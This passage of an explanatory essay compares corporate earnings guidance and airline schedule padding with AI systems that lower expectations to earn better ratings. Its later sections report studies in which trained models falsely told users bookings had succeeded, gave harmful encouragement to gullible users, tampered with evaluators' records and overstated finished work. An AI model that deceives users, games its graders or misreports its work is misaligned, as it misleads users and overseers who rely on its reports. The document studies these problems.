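Most audiences are probably a mixture. Suppose some clients believe every forecast, the rest are fully rational, and the assistant can't tell them apart. Saying "40" every time scores 80 with the believers and 50 with the others. On average, this beats the 60 points the assistant would get by binding itself to tell the truth only if more than a third of clients are believers. But once the assistant knows the result, even a few believers make "40" the best thing to say. If one client in ten is a believer, the assistant says "40" every time and averages 53 points, 7 fewer than it would get with binding honesty.

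## Companies and airlines judged against their own forecasts

Investors compare a company's quarterly profit with stock analysts' forecasts, which the company's managers help make. The US government compares a flight's arrival with the timetable, which the airline itself writes. Neither comparison comes from a model of disappointment, but in both cases a lower expectation makes the same result look better. There are decades of records on how companies and airlines responded.

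### Talking down profit forecasts

Analysts at banks and brokerages forecast each company's earnings per share, which is its profit divided by the number of shares. Managers influence these forecasts by giving *guidance*, which means publishing their own forecasts or hinting that the analysts' figures are too high or too low.

Suppose analysts start the quarter expecting $1.00 a share, cut their forecast to $0.94, and the company then earns $0.95. It has earned less than they first expected but beaten their latest forecast by a cent.

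In *The Rewards to Meeting or Beating Earnings Expectations*, Bartov, Givoly and Hayn (1999) looked for this pattern in 76,265 sets of quarterly results from 1983 to 1997. They compared actual earnings with the first forecast of the quarter and with the last one, made about 47 days later on average. Of the results that fell below the first forecast, 35.7% beat the last one, while only 15.9% of the results that matched or beat the first forecast missed the last one. If analysts had only been responding to news, the two figures should have been about the same. The gap between them was 10 percentage points up to 1993 and 32 points from 1994 to 1997.

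Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, found a similar pattern in 53,653 sets of results from 1984 to 2001. Throughout the period, analysts started out too optimistic and lowered their forecasts as the results approached. The typical final forecast was still too high in the 1980s, but from 1992 it was too low by only about one cent a share.

None of these figures record what managers told analysts. Richardson and colleagues cite two studies that come closer. In one, analysts' forecasts tended to switch from too high to too low around the time companies published their own. In the other, companies whose managers said they guided analysts were less likely to report disappointing earnings. Analysts have a reason to cooperate, because they depend on managers for information and may lose access if they annoy them.

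### Which companies do it

Executives who are about to sell shares have a reason to want results that beat expectations. By 1997, 80% of companies barred insiders from trading for a period before results were announced, so many executives sold just afterwards. A rule change in 1991 also let them sell shares immediately after exercising stock options, instead of waiting six months.

Richardson and colleagues found that companies met or beat the final forecast 66% of the time when insiders were net sellers after the results, and 54% otherwise. Among companies whose first forecast was too high, the final forecast became beatable in 27% of cases with net selling and 21% without. Companies about to issue new shares showed the same tendency.

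The relationship held after Richardson and colleagues allowed for company size, growth and profitability. Some executives probably sold because unexpectedly good results had raised the share price, but luck doesn't easily explain why the forecasts had come down first. Other researchers compared companies that just met forecasts with companies that just missed them. They found signs of downward guidance, but no more of it when managers were selling.

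In 2002, Dawn Matsumoto found evidence of other motives. Companies were more likely to meet or beat forecasts if they faced a high risk of lawsuits, if they relied heavily on the confidence of customers, workers or suppliers, or if large institutions owned more of their shares. Richardson and colleagues' results were consistent with hers.

### The share-price reward

Lowering a forecast is bad news, so it usually lowers the share price immediately. If investors gave news the same weight whenever it arrived, this fall would cancel the later rise from beating the lower forecast, and a company would gain nothing by lowering its forecast.

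Bartov and colleagues therefore measured returns from just before the first forecast to just after the results, adjusting for market movements. They compared companies whose earnings differed from the first forecast by similar percentages.

| Earnings compared with the first forecast | Average return if they beat the last forecast | Average return if they missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | +7.3% | +2.8% |
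| The same | +1.0% | −0.3% |
| Lower | −2.8% | −4.7% |

Overall, companies that beat the last forecast had returns almost 3 percentage points higher. The bottom row, which is the most relevant to deflation, covers companies that did worse than analysts first expected. Those that beat a lowered forecast lost less of their value.

Timing seems to explain the difference. In Bartov and colleagues' regression, extra earnings worth 1% of the share price were associated with a return of 0.73% if analysts had already added them to their forecasts, and 1.54% if they came as a surprise on the day of the announcement. Taken at face value, this means that lowering the last forecast by that amount reduces the return by 0.73 percentage points at first and adds 1.54 points later.

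Bartov and colleagues also tested whether investors gave less credit for beating a forecast that the company had probably talked down. They found a small reduction, but were cautious about it because they could only guess from the pattern of forecasts which companies had managed expectations.

Beating the forecast was also a sign of a healthier business, so the reward doesn't prove that investors were fooled. Among companies that had exceeded the first forecast by similar amounts, those that also beat the last one earned 5.7% on their assets the following year, compared with 2.9% for those that missed it. If investors had overreacted, the share-price gain should have disappeared over the next three years, but it didn't. In the journal version of the paper, Bartov and colleagues report that beating a forecast predicted future performance almost as well when managers had probably arranged it.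 Perhaps managers who know that business is improving are better able to arrange a good surprise.

Whether investors are loss averse is also unclear. Bartov and colleagues found that investors rewarded each unit of good surprise more than they penalized each unit of bad surprise. Richardson and colleagues cite a study by Skinner and Sloan that found the opposite, especially for fast-growing companies.

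Earnings guidance fits fairly well with three of the four premises behind the incentive to lower expectations. Share prices respond to the gap between results and expectations, managers can move those expectations, and doing so through guidance is usually easier than raising profits. The fourth premise, that lowering the expectation lowers nothing else in the score, does not hold because the share price drops when the forecast does. An executive who sells shares only after the results may still benefit from a lower forecast.

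### After the accounting scandals

Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal found in *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World* that, after the US accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, investors stopped rewarding companies for meeting or narrowly beating a forecast and gave smaller rewards for beating it by a wider margin. Companies narrowly beat forecasts less often. Managers also relied less on accounting choices that raise reported profit and more on guidance, perhaps because guidance was safer.

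Large US companies still beat earnings forecasts most of the time. According to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026), 87% of S&P 500 companies reported higher earnings per share than analysts had forecast for the second quarter of 2026. In late 2025, FactSet put the ten-year average at 75%. If analysts forecast the middle of the range they thought likely, companies should beat the forecasts about half the time. A strong economy helps many companies at once and can push the share far above half in one quarter, but a ten-year average of 75% is hard to explain by luck.

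Companies can beat analysts' forecasts even if managers didn't talk those forecasts down. For the third quarter of 2026, FactSet counted 70 companies with positive guidance and 41 with negative. FactSet's *S&P 500 Reporting Highest Revenue Growth Since 2022* shows that analysts were raising their quarterly forecasts that spring by the most in five years. They may still have raised them more slowly than profits rose. But managers can also raise guidance by less than they expect to deliver, and we can't tell from the beat rate which explanation is right.

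### Punctuality and the timetable

The US Department of Transportation counts a flight as on time if it arrives within 15 minutes of its scheduled arrival. An airline can therefore make a flight that is usually 20 minutes late count as on time by adding 10 minutes to its scheduled duration, a practice called *schedule padding*.

*Do Airlines Pad Their Schedules?* (Forbes, Yuan and Lederman, 2018) compared each airline's flights on a route with its own flights there in the same calendar month of other years. By 2016, scheduled times were about 8 minutes longer than in 1990, with the largest increases after 2008. Actual journey times had also increased, but by less, so flights arrived less late.

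Padding the timetable improves an airline's official record whether or not it fools anyone. Passengers who know about the padding may expect to land early, but the department compares the arrival time with the published timetable, not with what passengers believe. In terms of the four premises, the score uses a stated expectation instead of a held one, and the airline completely controls the stated one. A well-informed client can defeat a strategic forecaster by discounting the forecast, but a passenger who discounts the timetable doesn't change the airline's score.

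The 15-minute cut-off also hides how late flights are, because a flight that arrives 16 minutes late counts the same as one that arrives five hours late. Fortune (2025) reports an analysis by Tabarrok, a Harvard researcher, in which delays of three hours or more were four times as common as 30 years earlier, although the official on-time record had improved since 1987.

### Separating padding from congestion

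Timetables should get longer if airports get busier. To separate congestion from padding, Zhang, Salant and Van Mieghem (2018), in *Where did the time go?*, studied 43 million US flights from 1997 to 2017 on routes that the same airline had flown throughout. Their method has three steps:

1. For each airline and route, calculate the average time from gate to gate over the previous two years, and how much it varied.
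2. Count any scheduled time above that average as padding.
3. Work out how much padding the airline would need to have the same chance of finishing within the scheduled time as in 1997. Count the rest of the increase as strategic.

Suppose a flight takes 150 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and flight times follow a bell curve. A schedule of 160 minutes is long enough 84% of the time. To keep the same 84%, the airline needs 165 minutes if congestion raises the average to 155, or if the average stays at 150 but the standard deviation rises to 15. Neither of these increases is strategic, whereas an increase from 150 to 160 minutes while flight times stay the same is entirely strategic.

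The average scheduled flight time in the data rose 8.1% from its 1997 level. More time in the air accounted for 0.6 percentage points of the increase, more time on the ground for 3.4, and padding for 4.1, or about 6 minutes on a flight of average length. Around 90% of the extra padding was strategic. On Delta's route from Albuquerque to Atlanta, the average flight became 4 minutes longer, while the scheduled time increased by 16 minutes.

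Other estimates of padding are much higher, partly because people use different baselines. Zhang and colleagues compare the scheduled time with the average flight time, while some people in the industry compare it with the fastest possible flight time. Fortune gives Tabarrok's figure as 20 minutes on average.

Schedule padding also occurs outside the US. Fan's *Schedule creep* examined timetables for 200 busy routes worldwide from 1986 to 2016. Taylor (2019), in *Airlines are Padding Flight Schedules to Improve On-Time Statistics*, reports that the study found signs of padding even after allowing for traffic growth and congestion at particular airports. In the US, AirInsight (2026) reports that airlines flying between the same two cities can publish noticeably different flight times, which congestion alone doesn't easily explain.

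### Caution, uncertainty and reliability

In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, "strategic" means that an airline aimed for a higher chance of finishing within the scheduled time, not that it meant to mislead anyone. Airlines may have become more cautious because they wanted to keep their promises, just as a hospital might announce a longer wait than most patients will have. Cranky Flier's *Airline Schedule Padding Isn't Cheating* (2010) similarly defends padding as a balance between efficient operations and satisfied customers.

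Some of the added time probably made timetables more accurate. Mayer and Sinai (2003), in *Why Do Airlines Systematically Schedule Their Flights to Arrive Late?*, studied nearly 67 million US flights from 1988 to 2000. Airlines scheduled about as much time as a flight usually took from gate to gate but allowed nothing for departure delays, which averaged almost 8 minutes, so the average flight arrived more than 7 minutes late. Zhang and colleagues also leave departure delays out of their baseline, so their method would count any minutes an airline later added to cover these delays as strategic padding.

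Greater uncertainty about flight times is a weaker explanation. Flight times varied only slightly more in 2017 than in 1997, so an airline aiming for the same reliability would have needed little extra padding. In the earlier period, airlines scheduled less time when flight times were less predictable.

Zhang and colleagues found that airlines pad their schedules less when they face more competition. Two years after a new airline joined a route, the other airlines' target probability of finishing a flight within the scheduled time was 3.9 percentage points lower. After an airline left, the target was 3.1 points higher. This suggests that passengers care more about a short scheduled flight than about reliability, since competition should otherwise lead airlines to pad more. However, airlines don't join or leave routes at random.

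*To Pad or Not to Pad?* (Yimga, 2022) found that schedule padding was associated with higher fares, mainly because it raised airlines' costs. If passengers were willing to pay much more for the improved punctuality, airlines should also have been able to increase their profit margins.

Passengers may still value reliability when airlines provide it in other ways. Wang (2015), in *Service Competition in the Airline Industry*, studied the spare time airlines leave between flights and found evidence that they compete on this kind of quality. Spare time on the ground can stop a late arrival from delaying the next departure, whereas a longer scheduled flight time may change only the announced arrival time.

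### What stops forecasts from falling further

An assistant that maximized the score in the 40-or-80 job would give the lowest forecast that the client would believe. Airlines and companies have lowered expectations much less than that. Airlines have added a few minutes to scheduled flight times, and companies have beaten the final forecast by a cent. The 15-minute rule is one reason, because further padding adds almost nothing to the score once a flight is almost certain to count as on time.

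Padding flight schedules also costs money. Mayer and Sinai explain that airlines pay crews for the scheduled time or the actual time, whichever is longer, so they pay for the full scheduled time even when a padded flight lands early. The plane may make fewer trips in a day. Before most people booked online, travel agents' screens listed flights with shorter scheduled times first, so a padded flight could lose sales. The government was already publishing punctuality figures in the 1990s, but these costs seem to have outweighed the benefit of a better record.

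Zhang and colleagues put this trade-off in a formula. Let c be the cost of adding a minute to the timetable, including lost sales, and let l be the cost of each minute that the flight runs over its scheduled time, including passengers who don't come back. The airline does best when

chance of finishing within the scheduled time = 1 − c/l.

If a minute of lateness costs an airline twice as much as a minute of scheduled time (c), the airline should set a schedule that 50% of its flights will meet. The target rises to 75% if lateness costs four times as much, and to 90% if it costs ten times as much. The assistant in the job example loses nothing by promising less, so its c is zero and it has no reason to stop lowering expectations. Competition raises c for airlines because passengers can book a rival's flight with a shorter scheduled time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that airline mergers may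 have contributed to padding by reducing competition.

Reputation is a less dependable limit on lowering expectations. In 1991 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that for more than five quarters AST Research, a Californian computer maker, had led several analysts to expect at least five cents a share less than it went on to earn. The analysts then raised their forecasts far above the company's guidance. But Bartov and colleagues found that from 1983 to 1997 investors gave larger rewards to companies that beat forecasts regularly than to those that did so occasionally. Microsoft had beaten analysts' forecasts 47 times in a row, and Bartov and colleagues could not explain why the analysts kept setting them too low.

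## AI systems scored on people's reactions

A language model doing a job for a user often has more control over expectations than an airline or a company manager, because it tells the user what to expect, does the work and then describes the result. If a developer trains the model on users' ratings, the model's score can be sensitive to disappointment even though nobody specified that it should be.

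### How expectations get into ratings

Suppose a developer has a model take on many jobs like the 40-or-80 job and asks each user for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end.

1. The model tells the user what to expect. Its wording varies from one conversation to the next, so it sometimes says 60 and sometimes 40.
2. The user believes the message.
3. The model delivers a result worth 40 or 80, with even odds whatever it said.
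4. The user gives a thumbs-up if the result is at least as good as expected.
5. The developer adjusts the model to write more of what it wrote in conversations that ended with a thumbs-up.

Conversations that open with "60" get a thumbs-up half the time, and those that open with "40" always get one. After a few rounds of training, the model mostly says "40", even if nobody has mentioned expectations.

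Real users also care how good the result is, so the effect would be weaker than in this example. But expectations did influence shoppers' ratings of tires and people's ratings of language models, which suggests that ordinary ratings create some of the same incentive. This argument is based on how ratings and training work, not on a measurement of how strong the incentive is in any company's training data.

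Step 5 works only if the opening message gets some of the credit for the final rating. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that developers often give an agent (a model that works through a task using tools) a single reward at the end. Training can then reinforce everything the agent did along the way, including any forecast it gave.

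The incentive to lower expectations largely disappears if raters see only finished answers. A paid rater who compares two answers to the same request forms expectations from the request and the competing answer, so the model has no chance to lower them beforehand. The model could open its answer by warning that it may fall short, but the rater may see this as weakness next to a more confident answer.

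Collecting a rating after every message changes the incentive again. Suppose the user rates the forecast by how good it sounds, giving one point for each point promised, and later rates the result using the score from the job example.

| Forecast | Rating of the forecast | Average rating of the result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | 120 |

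The highest-scoring forecast is 80 if the developer trains each message only on the immediate reaction, but 40 if training counts both ratings. Extending the episode to cover both the promise and the delivery therefore replaces an incentive to oversell with an incentive to lower expectations.

### Whose evaluation counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example in which a longer episode stops a recommender system from showing clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement now but leaves users disillusioned later, so a system that looks one step ahead always shows it, while one that plans further ahead doesn't. They conclude that no episode length removes every incentive to influence people, because a longer episode includes some later costs of influence but also makes other kinds of influence possible or worthwhile.

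Carroll and colleagues extend the *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add θ (theta), the person's *cognitive state*, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person evaluates what happens. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another.

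In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores 100 by his new standards. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they happen, converting him produces a positive total from the third theory onward. The designer has to decide whether to judge the system by what Bob wanted before the influence, by what he wants afterwards, or by some other standard.

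A client's expectation is a belief, so it can be part of θ. Clients with different expectations disagree less than the two versions of Bob do. Whether they expect 40 or 80, they prefer a certain 80 to a certain 40, though they can disagree about risky options. With the usual weights, a client who expects 40 prefers the 40-or-80 job to a sure 58, while one who expects 58 prefers the sure 58. Their expectations mainly affect how high a score they give the same result, and that is enough to create an incentive to change those expectations.

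Suppose a client starts out too hopeful, expecting 80 from the 40-or-80 job, and believes whatever the assistant says. The table shows the average score under three choices of evaluator.

| Whose evaluation counts | Assistant says nothing | Assistant forecasts 60 | Assistant forecasts 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client before the forecast, expecting 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The client when the result arrives | 20 | 50 | 80 |
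| Someone who expects the true average of 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Scoring an AI system against the client's original expectation removes its incentive to lower that expectation, but also its incentive to correct a mistaken one. Scoring it against the later expectation rewards it for correcting the expectation from 80 to 60, and rewards it equally for then lowering it to 40 with a falsehood. The third choice, scoring it against what the client should have expected, requires someone else to decide what that is.

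Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. Under one, the system may not change how the person's cognitive state would have developed without it, which in the job example would rule out even an honest warning. Under another, a policy is acceptable only if every possible version of the person likes it at least as much as having the system do nothing. The false forecast meets this condition because it leaves the result unchanged, and a client with any fixed expectation would give that result the same score with or without the forecast.

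They place standard reinforcement learning from human feedback closest to judging by the person's final state, because raters evaluate an answer after reading it. In their view, this gives a model an incentive to influence raters by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. They also point out that the mathematics may not identify the right evaluator. The same formal example can make influence look welcome when it is used to describe a different kind of influence. Likewise, the formula for the assistant's score doesn't distinguish correcting someone from deceiving them.

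### Models trained on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what models learn when the users rating them are easy to influence. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the ratings using KTO and repeated the process.

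The conversations had 128,000 different starting points and covered therapy, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics. In the booking conversations, the user asked for a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool always returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down if the model mentioned it.

Within a few rounds, the model stopped admitting the error. Instead, it sometimes told the user the booking had succeeded or kept asking for details as if it hadn't tried to book. It also learned to cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

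This last tactic comes closest to strategic deflation, because a user who no longer looks forward to New York is less disappointed when the booking fails. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped falsely claiming success. It talked users out of booking instead, because the filter could recognise lies more easily than discouraging questions.

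In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. A forecaster trained in the same way might give deflated forecasts only to clients who seemed likely to believe them, and this could easily go unnoticed in an average over all clients.

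The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training on such ratings can produce, not how often real users give them. The models were also small by today's standards, although larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. A study by Wen and colleagues, which Smyth and colleagues cite, provides better evidence about real people. It found that training on human feedback can make a model better at convincing evaluators without making it correct more often.

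More recent agents have tried to influence their evaluators in other ways. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident that the testing organization METR reported in 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read the records of their work and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 records showed clear evidence of faked tool use.

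These cases show that training on people's reactions can teach a model to change what the evaluator believes, which is a necessary part of the argument for deflation. None of them shows a model lowering its forecast to get a better rating for the result. The bookings never succeeded, so the model couldn't promise little and then deliver more.

### How well models predict their own success

When researchers ask models to predict their own success, the models usually forecast too much, not too little.

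In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, although most were better than chance at predicting which ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. The researchers chose contracts that the model could complete half the time, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average, while a model that accepted only the ones it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered. Each model saw the results of the contracts it had accepted, but every model stayed overconfident. GPT 4.1 hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about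 half of its contracts and increased its profit, though it got no better at identifying the ones it could do.

Doing the work didn't reliably correct the forecasts either. In a third experiment, ten models worked on larger software tasks and re-estimated their probability of success after each tool use. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) similarly found that agents' estimates were less well calibrated after a task than before it. Seeing a plausible solution apparently doesn't help an agent judge whether it is correct.

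The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact figures don't describe today's best models. The Claude models became less overconfident from one generation to the next, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

Overconfidence lowers the assistant's average score, for example from 50 to 35 if it tells the client that the chance of 80 is 75% when it is really 50%. So the experimental results are not what one would expect if training had strongly rewarded low forecasts. But the experiments asked for a probability and didn't involve a client who would later rate the work, so a model might give a client a different forecast.

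A low forecast from a model can also be an ordinary mistake. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill at a task were fairly unreliable guides to their performance. The probabilities they gave for individual cases were often consistently too high in one subject or too low in another.

### How models report finished work

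Current models also tend to overstate what they have done. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a new training technique. The researchers gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and compared their techniques with a recent human one that neither had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable's brought no improvement.

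Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce some higher scores, and their records show they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described the methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

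In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days to work on two questions from unpublished research papers. They completed all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. One recurring problem was that the agents misjudged how good research has to be for publication. An agent that misjudges this could oversell its work without noticing.

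Smyth and colleagues measured overstatement in simpler tasks, where they could check the agents' claims against records of what the agents had opened. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a company's code or a set of mathematical proofs, and planted defects for them to find. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs |
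|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 13.3% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 18.7% |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 35.9% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, while agents that covered every file missed 32%. The researchers made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so the percentages don't apply to agents' work in general.

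*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents gave developers in real conversations and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of 339 such claims, which users had challenged and agents had then admitted or corrected, 69% overstated the success of the work. The 69% figure probably exaggerates how one-sided the errors are, because users have little reason to complain when a program works better than the agent said.

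### Why current training may favour overclaiming

An assistant can have an incentive to lower expectations and still inflate its reports, because a report written after the work can raise the client's opinion of the result without raising what they expected. Suppose a client expects 40, gets a result worth 40 and can't check it. An accurate report scores 40, while a report that the result is worth 80 scores 120 if the client believes it. The assistant therefore scores highest if it promises little before the work and then exaggerates the result.

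Current training probably encourages the second half of this strategy more than the first. In many training tasks, a grader evaluates the finished work and no client hears a forecast beforehand. If the grader can't easily check what the agent did, claiming success carries little risk, while admitting that the work is incomplete may lower the reward. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions, saying that graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

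Smyth and colleagues also suggest a second explanation, that the training tasks may have been easy enough for models to finish, so doing the work and saying it was done always went together. A model could then have learned to say the work was done without learning that this depends on doing it, and the difference would appear only on harder tasks. They didn't test either explanation.

The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the question. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, reports that models often misrepresent their work without any sign of planning to do so. They may write only that they will now summarise what they did. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, call deception strategic if it responds to rewards or instructions, so an inflated report doesn't count as strategic just because it is false.

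In the conversations where Yang and colleagues found users discovering false claims, 40% of user messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other conversations, and dealing with the problem took 4.3 further user messages on average. Inflated reports should therefore lower ratings more when developers collect the ratings after users have checked the work rather than immediately. But people who rate later may also remember what the agent promised, so if the developer applies their ratings to the whole conversation, the agent again has a reason to promise less.

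## What separates an honest forecast from a strategically low one

An AI agent may promise little because it is trying to earn a better rating later, because it is unsure of its ability, or because it has good reason to be careful when a broken promise would seriously harm the user. The wording alone rarely shows which reason applies, so we need to separate several qualities that people tend to lump together as "honesty".

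### Sincerity, accuracy and caution

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes three ways a weather forecast can be good: it can match what the forecaster thinks, match what then happens, or help people make decisions. For strategic deflation, five notions matter:

- *Sincerity* means that the forecast matches the forecaster's belief.
- *Accuracy* is how close the forecast comes to the result.
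- *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur.
- *Informativeness* is how much the forecast tells people that they didn't already know.
- *Caution* means deliberately stating a low percentile, a level that the result will probably beat.

Jolliffe (2008), in *The impenetrable hedge*, uses *hedging* to mean any difference between a forecaster's judgement and the forecast they issue, so a forecast hedged in this sense is insincere.

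A sincere forecaster can be incompetent, and an insincere statement can be accurate. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) retells a story by Sartre in which a prisoner thinks his comrade is hiding with cousins but tells the guards that the man is in the cemetery, and the guards find him there.

A calibrated forecast can also be useless. If an assistant says "an even chance of 80" before every 40-or-80 job, it is perfectly calibrated, even if it knows each time which result is coming. It lacks what the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, calls *resolution*, the ability to sort events into groups that turn out differently. The group also says that deliberately forecasting a rare event too often may be justified, despite the false alarms, when missing it would have serious consequences,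 as with fog at an airport.

In the job example, the average size of a forecast's error does not reveal deflation. A forecast of 60 always misses by 20 points, while a forecast of 40 is exactly right half the time and misses by 40 points otherwise. Both miss by 20 points on average, as does every other forecast between 40 and 80. Squaring the errors distinguishes the forecasts because it penalizes large misses more heavily. The average squared error is 400 for a forecast of 60 and 800 for a forecast of 40.

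### Three sincere statements about one job

Suppose the assistant knows only that 40 and 80 are equally likely. It could sincerely say any of the following. The scores use the same weights as before.

| Statement | What the client may come to expect | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| "At least 40" | 40 | 80 |
| "About 60" | 60 | 50 |
| "An even chance of 40 or 80" | 40 or 80, with even odds | 50 |

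Only "an even chance of 40 or 80" is a fully honest forecast, because it includes the assistant's uncertainty. "At least 40" is certain to be true. "About 60" sincerely states the average, but no job ever brings 60, and the client may not prepare for 40.

A client who knows the possible results may hear "at least 40" and still expect 60. But a client who takes 40 as the assistant's best guess will expect 40, and the assistant gains 30 points without saying anything false.

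Philosophers call this kind of statement a *palter*, a true statement made to deceive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Traditionally, lying is defined as requiring a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so Mary hasn't lied. Deceiving is defined as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false, so both Mary and the assistant can deceive with true statements.

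### The counterfactual criterion

A sincere forecast can still be strategic, so we could instead use a *counterfactual criterion*, which counts a forecast as strategically low if it would have been higher had the score not depended on the expectation.

The criterion can be applied only if the assistant has some other reason to prefer one forecast to another. If its score counted only the result, every forecast would score the same, and we couldn't tell what the assistant would have said. Suppose its score also subtracts one twentieth of the forecast's squared error. Without the expectation in the score, its best single-figure forecast is 60. With the expectation included, forecasting g points below 60 adds 1.5g points to the score and subtracts g²/20, so the best forecast is 45. By the criterion, the assistant has deflated its forecast by 15 points.

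In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues propose a similar test for intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he wouldn't start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction is a side effect. If the client were going to expect 45 whatever the assistant said, the assistant would rather say 60 and be more accurate, so it intends the low expectation.

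The two tests can disagree when a forecaster has more than one reason to be gloomy. Suppose a gloomy forecast brings a surgeon one point of extra gratitude later and one point from avoiding a long conversation about the odds, but causes half a point of discomfort. Either benefit alone outweighs the discomfort. The surgeon would still be gloomy without the gratitude, so the forecast isn't strategically low by the counterfactual criterion. Ward and colleagues' fuller definition lets an agent intend several outcomes together. Under that definition, the surgeon intends both benefits, because the surgeon would give the honest forecast only if both were guaranteed whichever forecast was given.

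An honest forecast can also fail the criterion. Suppose the true average is 60. A salesperson paid only for the sale might promise 80, but may promise 60 if their pay also depends on how satisfied the client is later. The forecast is lower because the salesperson's pay now depends partly on what the client expected, but it is also more honest.

So the criterion needs a second condition, which is that the client ends up expecting less than the forecaster's evidence supports. The condition refers to evidence rather than belief because the forecaster's beliefs may also be too low, as a later case shows.

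### The surgeon and the builder

When doctors prepare a family for a death that may not happen, they call it "hanging crepe", after the black cloth that mourners hung over their doors. The neurologist Joseph Friedman, quoted in Business Insider, calls it a "no-fail ploy". The doctor is proved right if the patient dies and seen as a savior if the patient lives.

Suppose a surgeon believes a patient has a 5% chance of dying. Telling the family "She probably won't survive" would be insincere. "She may not survive" is sincere and true, but uninformative, because the family can't tell whether the risk is 5% or 95%. It is also strategic if the surgeon says it to earn gratitude when the patient recovers, but not if the surgeon says it so that relatives can travel in time, because missing a death is worse than making an unnecessary trip. Only the surgeon who wants gratitude would have sounded more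 hopeful if that gratitude didn't depend on what the family expected.

Now take a builder who will most likely finish on 1 June and has a 90% chance of finishing by 20 June. He tells the customer, "20 June, and I meet dates like this nine times in ten." This forecast is cautious, but it violates none of the other notions. He may have picked a late date because customers hate delays, which would meet the first condition for strategic deflation. The second condition fails, since a customer who takes in the whole sentence knows that he will probably finish earlier. (Some customers will remember the date and forget the odds. Mentioning 1 June as well would help them.)

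If the same builder says only "20 June", he is still sincere in the sense that he is 90% sure he will finish by then, but the forecast is less informative. A customer who knows that builders quote safe dates will expect an earlier finish, while one who takes 20 June as the builder's best guess will be 19 days too pessimistic. The forecast is strategically low if the builder left out the odds to create that pessimism.

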